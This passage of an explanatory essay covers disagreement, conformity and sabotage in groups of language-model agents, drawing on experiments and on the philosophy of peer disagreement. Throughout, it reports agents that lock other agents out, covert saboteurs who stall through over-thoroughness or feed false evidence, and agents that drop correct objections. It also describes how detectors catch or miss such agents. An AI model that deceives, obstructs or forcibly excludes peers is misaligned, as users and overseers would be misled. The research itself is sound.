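A companion test measured the opposite weakness. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 also did well on the hidden profiles, which suggests that a more capable model can make fewer errors of both kinds.

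### Agents that won't move

*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) restages the jury deliberation from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Twelve agents played the film's jurors, each with the full case file, a set of biases, a speaking style and a list of arguments to raise. In two of the three conditions, their instructions fixed the opening vote at eleven to one for conviction. The jurors voted every twelve turns, and the deliberation ended without a verdict if three votes in a row brought no change.

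Seventeen of the 18 deliberations ended that way, and the other, among Llama jurors with no assigned opening vote, ended in acquittal. With GPT-4o, about one juror changed its vote per deliberation in every condition. Llama-4-Scout juries averaged 2.0 vote changes per deliberation with the standard instructions, 3.3 without an assigned opening vote, and 6.0 with instructions to weigh all the evidence fairly and update their positions.

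Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback, but that is only a guess, since the two models differ in many other ways and each condition had only three runs. The roles are a simpler explanation, because an agent told to play a prejudiced, angry man and given his arguments would be out of character if it gave in. Removing the assigned vote didn't make GPT-4o less rigid, but its jurors still had their biases to act out. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, where it had no role, GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers without reading anything new. Its copies had disagreed on those questions, so it was probably unsure of many of them. Even so, it is hard to call the model either stubborn or compliant in general.

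Assigned tasks can have a similar effect. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions for the same program and repeated the experiment 120 times per model. Most runs with two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either never settled or ended when one agent forcibly shut the others out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those an agent had first locked the others out.

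Agents can also hold out less openly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, which studied groups of people and agents. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired participants described the same abstract shape, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved toward the agents' way of describing the shape more than agents moved toward theirs. The reverse seemed to happen when agents made up only an eighth of the group, but that was just three agents, too few to establish this.

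In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more of their partners' wording than agents did. Between the first and second halves of the game, people's tendency to stick to their own earlier wording also increased more than agents' did, by 0.143 compared with 0.059 on one measure.

Part of this apparent firmness may come from the agents' similarity to one another. They ran on the same model and described the shape in similar terms from the start, so an agent paired with another agent had little reason to change, while a person kept seeing much the same description. The task also had no right answer, so nobody can say who should have changed their description. Still, persistence made agreement harder. When a third of the participants were agents, the final descriptions were 23% less alike than in groups made up only of people. Telling those agents to stick more closely to their own wording reduced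 agreement by a further 9.6%.

### How often does one agent refuse to budge?

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified what went wrong in 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer. A debate could fall into more than one category.

| What went wrong | Debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent clung to its position despite counterarguments or evidence | 5 | 0.2% |
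| Relevant information did not reach the others | 29 | 0.9% |
| Agents ignored good evidence or barely challenged weak reasoning | 156 | 4.9% |
| An agent contributed little or nothing | 186 | 5.8% |
| Agents did not use a correction that someone had raised | 494 | 15.4% |
| The group agreed too early | 1,913 | 59.6% |
| The group kept a wrong framing after a correction | 1,993 | 62.1% |

Dogmatic refusal was far rarer than ignored evidence or empty contributions. Sycophancy, in which an agent defers to others instead of judging a claim for itself, appeared only once. These two counts understate how often agents hold out or give way when they shouldn't, because most of this behavior falls under the categories that describe the group. When a group keeps a wrong framing after a correction, several agents are holding out together, and when a group agrees too early, some of its members may have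 given way. The classification does show that an individual agent rarely holds out obstinately against its peers.

The count covers only debates that ended in a wrong answer, so it leaves out stubborn agents whose group outvoted them and got the right answer. A language model assigned the labels, although they agreed well with human judgments on a sample of 200 debates. Nobody had given the agents a reason to obstruct, so the figures are weak evidence about version C of the software review.

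In the same study, a minority that was right usually lost. Across debates with both right and wrong outcomes, a correct minority lost in 13.5% and prevailed in 5.8%. Larger groups were harder to persuade. In groups of seven, a correct minority lost in 17.7% of debates and prevailed in 2.5%, compared with 11.4% and 7.9% in groups of three.

### What makes an agent firm or compliant?

How firmly an agent holds its position can depend on whether it can see its own earlier answer. When Ni and Zou replaced that answer in the transcript with a note saying only that the agent had submitted one, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 89% of questions instead of 8%. The rate rose from 39% to 73% with the larger Qwen model and from 25% to 36% with Gemma, but fell from 90% to 71% with Llama. A developer who trims old messages to save space could therefore make a firm agent compliant without changing the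 model.

Agents also hold out better when they have a fact that settles the matter. In Mansuri and colleagues' tests, agents withheld the least on HiddenBench, where each private clue ruled out one option, and the most on the medical cases, where even the crucial clue looked weak beside the shared description of the patient. Ni and Zou's scripted peers persuaded the agent least often when they accepted its intermediate fact and got only the last step wrong, for example by agreeing that the building is in Spain but calling Rome its capital. The smaller Qwen model never gave in to this.

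The number of opponents matters less if one of them is persistent. A single scripted peer that stated a wrong answer once moved at most 10% of Ni and Zou's agents, but Huang and colleagues' single advocate had 16 rounds to repeat itself and left nearly half the group with the false answer. Prior knowledge gave little protection. Two of Huang and colleagues' models knew 85% of the facts in one dataset before the discussion began. With three advocates present, agents running on one model ended with the false answer on 25% of the facts they had known, and agents running on the other did so on 80%.

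None of these experiments reproduced the software review, but they suggest how its five agents would behave. In version A, the fifth agent has a failing test and would probably keep objecting, at least while it could still see the test and its own earlier messages. If it had only a faint clue that no other reviewer had, it would probably give in to four confident peers, and might come to agree with them. The four have read the same description of the release and would tend to keep their shared view even after a correction. The obstructor in version C has instructions to delay the release, and agents with an assigned task or role were among the least likely to change their positions. Without safeguards, a group like this is likely to lose the honest doubts that are hardest to prove, while an agent instructed to object keeps objecting.

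## Can a dissenter be judged from the record of a discussion?

A group that misses honest doubts and tolerates determined objectors needs a way to tell sincere dissent from obstruction. The record of a discussion holds every message, vote and change of mind, and a program can count the signs of good and bad faith in it more consistently than the members can. Most tests of such programs check whether the dissenter is right, because researchers can compare that with an answer key, while sincerity is much harder to score.

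### Predicting when the minority is right

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three agents debate 1,754 questions from six benchmarks on science, mathematics, common sense and factual judgment. The agents ran on small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One was an auditor told to resist conformity, one an analyst who weighed all arguments fairly, and one a challenger who tried unconventional ideas. They answered alone, then debated for two rounds, stating each time whether they had changed their position and why.

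On 686 questions the final vote was two to one, and in 175 of those (25.5%) the lone agent was right. A referee who reversed the majority in exactly those 175 cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

He and colleagues scored each way of deciding when to reverse the majority by its net gain:

net gain = (right reversals − wrong reversals) / all questions.

Wrongly reversing a majority vote therefore cancels the gain from a correct reversal. The paper's own method is a classifier, a statistical program trained on debates with known answers to estimate the probability that the minority is right. It reverses the vote only if that probability exceeds a threshold.

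| Method | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37% |
| Best single feature of the debate | 7 | 3 | +0.23% |
| Simpler classifier (logistic regression) | 24 | 12 | +0.68% |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71% |
| Perfect referee | 175 | 0 | +9.98% |

The judge read the whole debate and found many more correct minorities than the classifier did, but it also wrongly overturned 94 majorities. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models. Shared blind spots may be part of the reason, but the comparison also favors the classifier, which was trained on labeled examples and could keep the majority's answer when it was unsure. A newer judge might do better.

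By He and colleagues' count, the majority was right in 74.5% of the split votes, and the group was right in 74.3% of all votes. Unanimous answers were therefore no more reliable than two-to-one answers, which is odd. Either the models shared their mistakes remarkably often, or the 511 "wrong" reversals include some splits in which both sides were wrong and a reversal would have done no harm.

### Which signs mattered

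The classifier builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It works from 22 features of a debate:

- Ten describe how the agents argued. They include the number of changes of position, whether the minority held its position throughout, how often each side brought new arguments, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received.
- Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the agents gave at the start.
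- Eight come from GPT-4o, which read the debate without knowing the correct answer. It graded each side's reasoning from 1 to 5, noted whether the minority had found an error in the majority's logic, and counted the agents that had switched sides without a substantive reason.

The trees relied most often on the number of endorsements for the minority's reasoning, the number for the majority's, and the difference between them. He and colleagues suggest that a majority's lead is shaky when the minority's reasoning has received nearly as many endorsements. The next most used features were the number of agents that had switched without a good reason and the difference between the two sides' grades for reasoning.

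The feature closest to Moscovici's idea of consistency, whether the minority held its position throughout, was not among the top five. This is weaker evidence against consistency than it seems, because a decision tree can split a count at several points but a yes-or-no feature at only one.

Removing whole groups of features is a better test. Without the ten features about how the agents argued, the net gain fell to 1.14% and wrong reversals rose from 9 to 15. Without GPT-4o's assessments, the net gain was 1.43%. Removing the four voting features made almost no difference. Two of them could never have helped, because when three agents split two to one, the margin is always one vote and the number of final answers is always two.

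### Mistaken minorities that looked right

He and colleagues examined the nine wrong reversals. Three involved ambiguous questions on which both answers were reasonable. In the other six, the minority was wrong but behaved much as correct minorities did. It held its position, offered arguments that seemed independent, or reasoned with great confidence.

The auditor, which was instructed to resist conformity, was the lone dissenter in most of the nine. If an agent is told to hold out, its persistence is little evidence of whether it is right. The same is true of the obstructor in version C of the software review, because its second task gives it a reason to object whatever the evidence.

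The gain of 1.71% is probably too optimistic. For each benchmark, He and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest net gain among those that overturned at most 5% of correct majorities. They reported the gain on the same predictions they had used to choose the threshold. This procedure was unlikely to show a loss on any benchmark, because a very high threshold overturns almost no majorities and so loses almost nothing. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the best net gain was 1.08%. Retraining the classifier with 20 different random seeds gave gains between 1.31% and 2.00%, but every run used the same 686 debates.

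Some of the results also rest on very few cases. On a test of what pronouns refer to, the whole gain came from one reversal, and on a test of truthfulness it came from three. The best result was on school mathematics, where the classifier made 11 correct reversals and no wrong ones. A lone agent in a mathematical debate can often point to the line where the others miscalculated, and anyone can check that line.

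Nobody had told these agents to mislead the others, so the study is about correctness, not sincerity. Such a classifier would probably give a high score to an obstructor with a sound complaint about the backup schedule and a low score to a sincere agent that repeats a mistaken worry.

### One unreliable scout among four

Contradictions between messages can also reveal an unreliable source. In Anthropic's experiment with four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied, the agent receiving their reports was not warned that any might be unreliable.

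Suppose only one scout lies. If scout A reports that the north road is fast and scout B reports that it is slow, the agent can't tell which of them is lying. If scout C has also seen the road and calls it fast, B must be the liar, because A and C can't both be lying. The agent can then discount what B reports about other roads, including those that no other scout has seen.

Anthropic compared its models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even contradictory ones. "Learn who lies" drops a scout's reports as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting every report and knowing exactly who was lying, and the models ranked in the same order across four scenarios.

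Anthropic found that even the weaker models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but they were not disposed to act on this without prompting. *Under the Influence* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about agents that take advice. The agents could evaluate an adviser's plans accurately but trusted the adviser too readily. In some cases, an explicit prompt was enough to correct this. But prompting can have drawbacks, as Berdoz and colleagues found when they warned agents about saboteurs.

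This way of catching a liar depends on overlap between what the scouts have seen. If only scout B has seen the north road, nobody can contradict or confirm its report. In a hidden profile, the decisive facts are each known to only one member, so a group that ignored every uncorroborated claim would discard them.

The overlapping reports also have to come from separate observations. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) describes groups whose members each held part of the evidence. One deceptive agent with a key piece made the group much worse at working out the facts, and honest agents kept repeating its false evidence after it had left. Several agents were then making the same claim, which all of them had from one source. The paper recommends that designers separate first-hand evidence from repetition and check where each claim came from.

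In version A of the software review, the failing test creates this kind of overlap because each of the other agents can run it separately. Three peers who only repeated the fifth agent's report would add nothing.

Contradictions show that a source is unreliable, not that it is dishonest. A scout with a faulty sensor would also contradict two others, and the agent should discount its reports but not conclude that it is lying.

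### Agents that hide what they want

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, tested whether a program could find an agent secretly working against its team while appearing to cooperate. Their detector reads only what an outside user could see. It infers each agent's character from its messages, watches for changes, and asks follow-up questions to expose inconsistencies.

The detector caught between 56% and 78% of the agents that hid their intentions, depending on what they were doing and how the team was organized. Between 16% and 25% of the agents it flagged were innocent. Agents that openly asserted made-up facts were much easier to find, and the detector caught as many as 95% of them.

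Agents that obstructed through excessive thoroughness were the hardest to catch, and the detector found 56% to 64% of them. They did little damage to the answers. On one set of general-knowledge questions, teams of equals were right 83% of the time with such a member and 85% without one. But their discussions used 68% more text. This behavior most closely matches version C and the over-caution that the wartime sabotage manual recommended as an excuse.

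Xie and colleagues did not test the detector on honest agents that were unusually cautious or kept disagreeing, whom it seems most likely to accuse by mistake. The share of flags that are correct would also fall in ordinary use, where saboteurs are presumably rarer than in the experiment.

Some researchers have looked for dishonesty more directly. *Telling FIBS* (2026) concerns knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them false. It leaves out deceptive intent and statements that are true but misleading. Even this narrower task requires evidence of what a model believes, which is hard to establish in general. One kind of evidence is the information available to the model, such as a tool's output.

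Suppose the log shows that the fifth agent looked up the last backup and found that it ran an hour ago. If the agent then tells its peers that there has been no backup for nine days, the log gives them strong evidence of a lie. But the obstructor in version C may never need to lie, in which case even a perfect detector of falsehoods would pass all its messages.

### How often do honest agents get flagged?

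*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) reports error rates for a detector that scores each agent's messages and blocks the lowest scorers. In groups of eight agents, three of them malicious, it wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of malicious ones. If only one agent in twenty were malicious, a detector with error rates in the middle of those ranges would flag about two honest agents for every malicious one it caught.

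The detector also does not distinguish mistaken agents from malicious ones. Feng and Pan trained it on debates they had labeled by whether the answer was correct, so it learned to give wrong answers low scores regardless of who gives them or why. It also blocks a fixed number of the lowest scorers in each round, so it would block agents even in a group where all of them are honest.

None of these figures separates honest agents that disagreed from honest agents that went along, but *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (2026) does. Its detector permanently excluded an honest agent in one of 254 cases (0.39%) where the agent differed from its peers' most common answer, compared with 1.45% of cases where it agreed. The result is encouraging, but the detector uses a model's internal activity instead of its messages, and the agents were giving different answers to test questions rather than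 objecting round after round.

Agents that judge one another from messages alone can suspect honest agents as often as deceptive ones. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), language models played 100 games of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify the hidden werewolves among them. On the honest side, a Seer can secretly learn one player's role each night and a Doctor can protect one player. After every statement, the other players judged whether it was deceptive. On average, 60% of them flagged a statement by a Werewolf, compared with 62% for the Seer, 61% for the Doctor and 50% for ordinary Villagers.

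The Seer and the Doctor drew suspicion because they held back what they knew. Suspicion of the Seer averaged 57% before it revealed its findings and 49% afterward. An honest reviewer that hints at a problem while still building a test may look evasive in the same way.

More rounds made Werewolves easier to distinguish from other players. Suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over a game, while suspicion of Villagers and the Doctor stayed level, and the difference became clear by the third round. These figures are only a rough guide because some of the paper's totals are inconsistent, and the honest players labeled about 70% of their own statements as deceptive, which suggests that the models applied the term very loosely.

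Accusations can mislead a group as well. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tracked what models believed before and after one Werewolf player accused another. The models generally became more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser. The shift was larger when they already trusted the accuser, even if the accuser was on the wolves' side. Larger models were better at identifying players' roles, but they too tended to accept accusations. If one of the four reviewers says that the fifth is stalling, the other three may therefore start to suspect it too. An obstructor could also turn a group against an honest reviewer by accusing it first.

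People make a related mistake. In *Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025), 25 participants in groups of five discussed topics on a simulated forum while one member of each group secretly spread false information. Participants tended to suspect whoever held a minority view and to overlook friendly, inconspicuous players. The study was small and exploratory, but it suggests that a saboteur could avoid suspicion by agreeing politely with everyone.

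### What one discussion leaves open

The reviewers can answer some questions about a dissenter from the record. In version B, the record shows that a peer has already addressed the worry about power cuts, so the reviewers can set the objection aside if the peer was correct.

An agent's record over many tasks can show whether its failures form a pattern. *DART* (2026) describes a system that tracks agents' work across tasks and removes those whose recent output looks corrupted too often. It caught all three planted saboteurs and flagged none of the 19 honest agents, although it took longer to catch saboteurs that did honest work part of the time. Nineteen honest agents are too few to establish the false-alarm rate, because a system that wrongly flagged one honest agent in ten would still have about a one-in-seven chance of flagging none of them.

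*DART* judges agents by the quality of finished work. A similar history of objections would be useful only if someone later checked which ones were sound. If the team ships despite the fifth agent's warning and never counts the customer records afterward, the warning goes into the history as another delay.

In version C, the messages may never be enough to tell whether the fifth agent is acting in good faith, because an honest reviewer who kept finding faults could have written the same ones. The agent's instructions would settle the question, but only someone outside the group, such as an engineer, can read them.

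## When should an agent yield, and when should it hold its position?

The four reviewers may never learn why the fifth agent objects, but they still have to decide whether to ship, and the fifth agent has to decide whether to keep objecting. Each agent can treat its choice as a question about evidence by estimating how likely the migration is to lose records, given everything it knows, including that its peers disagree. Philosophers have long argued over how much disagreement alone should count.

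### Splitting the difference

Suppose the fifth agent and one peer have read the same script. The fifth agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the script can lose records, the peer thinks 20%, and the two have equally good track records as reviewers. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends the equal weight view, that each should give the other's judgment as much weight as its own. Both would then move to about 50%. The philosopher David Christensen has also argued that peers should come close to splitting the difference.

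Elga's main argument is that favoring oneself has absurd results. Suppose two equally good reviewers judge 100 scripts and disagree about 20 of them. If one reviewer assumed each time that it was 70% likely to be right, it would expect to have been right in 14 of those 20 cases. It could then conclude, without anyone checking the scripts, that it was the better reviewer.

The equal weight view allows an agent to give some opinions more weight than others. The agent should imagine that it had known the circumstances of the disagreement before working on the question, and ask how likely it would have thought itself to be right. If the fifth agent knows that a peer loaded only half of the script, it can favor its own reading. It can usually do the same if the peer's answer is absurd. In Christensen's example, two friends work out how to divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while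 the other gets $280.

But an agent can't treat a peer's position on the disputed question as evidence that the peer is unreliable. If the four reviewers consider the fifth unreliable only because it thinks the migration is unsafe, they are using their own answer to decide whose answer to trust.

Critics object that the view would leave people without firm opinions on anything controversial. Elga replies that people who disagree about abortion, for example, usually disagree about many related questions too, so they never regarded each other as equally reliable on the subject. That may be true of people, but it is a risky principle for a group of agents, because four reviewers with the same attitude to risk could use it to dismiss a fifth whose attitude differs.

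### Letting the original evidence count

Kelly (2011) objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people compare opinions. In one of his examples, the evidence supports only a 30% probability for a hypothesis, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They split the difference and settle on 80%, which the equal weight view implies is reasonable. It would also imply that two reviewers who had both misread the script could reach a reasonable conclusion just by averaging their opinions.

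On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, a person should weigh both the original evidence and peers' opinions of it. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it to colleagues one at a time, each of whom independently decides that it is unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, because the colleagues' verdicts are evidence of a mistake. But a correct proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's doubt doesn't outweigh it. The colleagues' opinions come to outweigh the proof only as more of them independently reject it.

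Both views concern people who share their evidence, so in version A of the software review the fifth agent first has to show its peers the failing test. If they examine it and still disagree, then on the equal weight view the fifth agent's confidence should depend only on who believes what. On Kelly's view, it should stay more confident than the equal weight view allows if the test really is sound. In version B, the script checks the new copy before it deletes anything, so the evidence is against the fifth agent, and on both views it should move toward its peers.

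Kelly seems right that the quality of the evidence should matter, but an agent may find his view hard to apply. A reviewer will think the evidence supports its position whether it has read the script correctly or misread it, and Kelly accepts that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning. The fifth agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own judgment, such as a test its peers can run.

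### Agreement without accuracy

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to leave honest reasoners little room to disagree. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and correctly update them on what each learns privately. Suppose also that their resulting estimates for some claim are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Then the estimates must be equal, even if the two have never shared their evidence.

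If agents still disagree after exchanging estimates, at least one of these assumptions must be false. The stubborn agent in version B isn't updating on the answer it received. The obstructor in version C isn't reporting its real estimate. Agents with different instructions may also start with different beliefs about how often migrations go wrong. The group can use the theorem to identify possible causes of the disagreement, but not to determine which assumption has failed.

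It also doesn't guarantee that the agreed estimate will be accurate, because agents that share only their conclusions can miss what they would learn by sharing facts. Suppose a release will crash if, and only if, two servers have different settings, and each setting is equally likely to be on or off. One reviewer knows the first server's setting and another knows the second's. Each puts the chance of a crash at 50%, so they agree, and repeating their estimates would teach them nothing. If they told each other the settings, they would know whether the release will crash.

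### Four peers or one?

How much weight an agent should give a majority depends heavily on whether its members could have made different mistakes. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and four peers, each right 70% of the time, all disagree with it. Either the agent is wrong and all four peers are right, or the reverse.

If the peers' errors are independent of one another and of the agent's, the probability that the peers are right is

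(0.2 × 0.7<sup>4</sup>) / (0.2 × 0.7<sup>4</sup> + 0.8 × 0.3<sup>4</sup>) = 0.88.

If the peers are copies that always err together, their four answers amount to one:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37.

The agent should yield in the first case and hold its position in the second, although it sees the same four messages in both. If its peers are independent, it should yield once two of them disagree with it.

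| Independent peers who disagree | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 88% |

Even occasional copying makes unanimous agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the four peers are copying one another and a 70% chance that they are judging independently. The probability that they are right is then about 50%. Four independent peers would all be wrong less than 1% of the time, but four copies would all be wrong 30% of the time, so a unanimous mistake is much more likely to come from copying.

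Real agents seldom know these accuracy rates, and the fifth reviewer may run on the same model as the others, in which case its errors aren't independent of theirs either. The four can do the same calculation. If they are copies of one another, a lone dissenter with a better record is more likely to be right than they are.

Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and Elga makes a similar allowance. Jennifer Lackey disputed this in 2013. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses her argument using a logic exam with three students, where one, Chad, copies an answer from another, Beth. Lackey argues that Chad's agreement can still add support if he checked Beth's answer or her reliability before adopting her answer. If he copied blindly, she agrees that his agreement adds nothing, but she attributes this to his irrationality rather than his dependence on Beth.

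Barnett accepts that checking matters but thinks dependence explains why. He holds that a second opinion adds nothing if anyone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. If Chad might have found a mistake and changed the answer, nobody could have been certain that he would agree, so his agreement adds something. Barnett also imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the same fallible method and never misapply it. Their opinions count as one even if they have never met, because anyone could have known in advance that they would agree.

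Barnett's account suits agents well, because copies of a model with the same prompt and files resemble those millions more than they resemble Chad. It also suggests that agreement from a peer that really checks a verdict can be nearly as informative as agreement from one that starts from scratch. Suppose one reviewer is right 70% of the time, and a second accepts its verdict unless a check finds a mistake. The check catches half of the first reviewer's mistakes and never flags a correct verdict. When the two agree, they are right 82% of the time. Two independent reviewers, each right 70% of the time, would be right 84% of the time when they agreed.

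### Ten reviewers and one test

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in which unanimity was misleading. In the first campaign, more than 80 agents examined OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They reported a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered versions of it and watching how the software responds. Ten agents assigned to review the finding, including one running on a more capable model, all confirmed it.

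Another agent, which had seen none of this discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The software returned identical values in both cases that used a wrong key, so an attacker would have learned nothing by comparing them. The reviewers had all assumed that valid padding meant the software had recovered the real key, but this is true only for the original message, not for the altered ones an attacker would send. Because they shared this assumption, further discussion among them was unlikely to expose it.

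Agents in the same project also unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a color management library. They thought triggering it would take a file of at least 174 megabytes, which no attacker could plausibly deliver. An agent assigned instead to look for other ways to trigger the flaw found one that took only 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw later received an entry in the public catalog of security vulnerabilities.

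These are a few striking cases from a one-person project, and Agarwal did not test which part of the method made the difference. They can't show how often unanimous agents are wrong, but they suggest that a group should be most interested in testing a conclusion when all its members reached it by the same reasoning.

### Recording answers before discussion

Agents that start out disagreeing can quickly become unanimous. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct. The models first answered alone, then answered again in three rounds after seeing each other's verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. The results below cover the 291 pieces for which the study's program could read every model's verdict in every round.

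| | Unanimous | Individual verdicts changed | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5% | – | 91.8% |
| After round 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| After round 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| After round 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and no judge dissented on any of them. One judge had spotted a bug but dropped the point, writing that the majority had "correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

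The judges' arguments explain little of the change. On 280 pieces of code, Shu also asked the judges to take a second careful look without telling them anything about their peers. This alone produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity that came with full discussion. Showing the judges their peers' verdicts without the reasoning produced 91.5% of it. When Shu invented the peers' verdicts at random, 89.5% of the judges' changes went toward the invented majority. Hao and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o often changed its answer with nothing new to read. Models therefore seem to revise partly because they are asked again, and peers influence the direction of the change.

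Discussion reduced the disagreement among the seven judges, which made a later check useless. Shu replaced one judge's vote at a time with the result of running a fifth of the available tests on the code. One vote can change a seven-member majority only when the split is four to three. Before the discussion, the judges split four to three on ten pieces of code, and the test result corrected the verdict on two of them. They split this way on only two pieces after the first round and none after the second, and the test result changed no verdicts in any of the three rounds.

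The 291 pieces of code were easier than average, because the judges had disagreed far more often on the code that dropped out. Most of the unreadable verdicts came from one model, but the same pattern appeared when that model was excluded, and also in a smaller experiment on mathematics problems.

A group should record each agent's answer before any agent reads a peer's or is asked to reconsider. Tests are a good use of time where agents' first answers differ, though those answers aren't necessarily better than later ones. Across all 600 pieces of code, the first majority was right 65.3% of the time when the split was four to three and 85.5% of the time otherwise. If one of the four software reviewers initially had doubts about the migration, the record would preserve them even after that reviewer had gone along with the others.

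### What should change an agent's mind?

An agent can ask whether its peers would have been just as likely to send a message if they were wrong. Kelly compares other people's opinions to litmus paper, which is evidence of acid because it turns red in acid and not in other liquids. The obstructor in version C would object to the release whether or not the migration was safe, like litmus paper that turns red in any liquid. Its vote therefore shouldn't change anyone's position, though its claims may still be worth checking.

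A checkable fact can outweigh many opinions. Suppose the agent with 80% accuracy has only read the script, and four independent peers disagree with it. It should now think it has only a 12% chance of being right. Then it runs a test, which fails. Suppose such a test fails on 60% of migrations that lose records and, because of mistakes in the test itself, on 2% of safe ones. The failure is then 30 times as likely if the agent is right, which raises the probability from 12% back to 80%. The figures are invented, but the agent's peers should also expect a sound test to change their estimates a lot.

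An agent should also change its mind when it learns of a specific error in its reasoning. If a peer points to the line where the script checks the new copy, and the line is there, the worry about a power cut no longer has a basis. A new derivation that reaches the same result by a different route should change the agent's mind too, because it probably wouldn't repeat a mistake in the first. An agent under pressure to yield can work through the problem again without looking at its peers' answers, and developers could try to train this habit.

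Repetition adds nothing once an agent has understood the point, even when the repeated messages are its own. Ni and Zou found that some models gave in much more often when they could no longer see their earlier answer, which suggests that they had held firm partly because they had already committed themselves. The fifth agent should hold its position because the test fails, and it should be able to say so without mentioning how often it has objected.

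An agent should give weight to a peer's confidence only if that confidence has matched accuracy in the past. Elga counts each person's confidence among the circumstances of a disagreement, so an agent has some reason to listen to a peer that is usually right when certain. Without that history, a confident tone could come from a sound argument, a bad one, or an instruction to sound sure. Before relying on a headcount, an agent should also find out whether the voters used different evidence or methods, and which of them answered before seeing the others' answers.

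### Accepting a decision without believing it is right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement distinguishes disagreements about what to believe from disagreements about what to do. Groups of agents need the same distinction. A reviewer might conclude a migration is probably safe but still want to delay it, because even a 12% chance of losing customers' records is too high. Another might think the records are at risk but accept the migration because the team can easily restore them.

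A dissenter that loses the vote can record its disagreement without blocking the release. It can write that it still puts the chance of lost records at 60%, cite the attached test as its reason, and say that it will not obstruct the decision. It can also ask the team to count the records afterward to see whether any were lost. Committees sometimes record dissent formally in a minority report.

This differs from withholding because the agent's stated answer still matches its private one. In Mansuri and colleagues' model, a correct minority dies out when its members hide their answers and then adopt the majority's. An agent that openly accepts a decision does neither, and an agent that joins later can still find the objection and its reasons. The four reviewers can also go ahead without having to wear the fifth agent down.

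Developers should make sure that agents don't read an instruction to respect the group's decision as an instruction to change their estimates. An agent that reports 60% before the vote and 5% after it, with no new evidence in between, has confused accepting the decision with agreeing with it. But if the harm from a decision would be severe and irreversible, the dissenter has a better case for escalating than for going along.

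### Is another round worth its cost?

Another round of discussion is worth having if it could improve the decision often enough to justify the time it takes and any good decisions it spoils. In Shu's experiment, rounds two and three almost never changed a verdict and left the majority's accuracy unchanged. Agents that have exchanged their reasons and have nothing new to examine should probably stop.

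Unlike a round spent repeating that the fifth agent is outnumbered, a round that brings in new evidence can save time, even when the dissenter is probably wrong. Suppose the four reviewers think there is a 12% chance that the migration loses records, and that repairing the damage would take 100 hours. A test that catches the fault 60% of the time would save 7.2 hours on average (0.12 × 0.6 × 100). If the test takes an hour to set up and run, the reviewers should run it, even though they expect it to pass.

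Before continuing, the group can ask each member what it would do in the next round that it hasn't already done. The fifth agent in version A might offer to run its test with customer edits switched off. The agent in version B might only be able to raise the power cut again, in which case the group can record its objection and move on. The obstructor in version C will always have another topic, so the reviewers should compare the work of checking each new claim with the harm that checking it would prevent.

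## When should an agent escalate, and when should a peer be excluded?

If a group has run every test worth running and its members still disagree, it can overrule the objector, escalate the question or exclude the objector. Escalation is most useful when more evidence wouldn't help, for example because two users have given conflicting instructions. Exclusion makes sense only if the group would do better without the objector, which depends on both what the objector contributes and how likely it is to be hostile.

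### Three agents with incompatible orders

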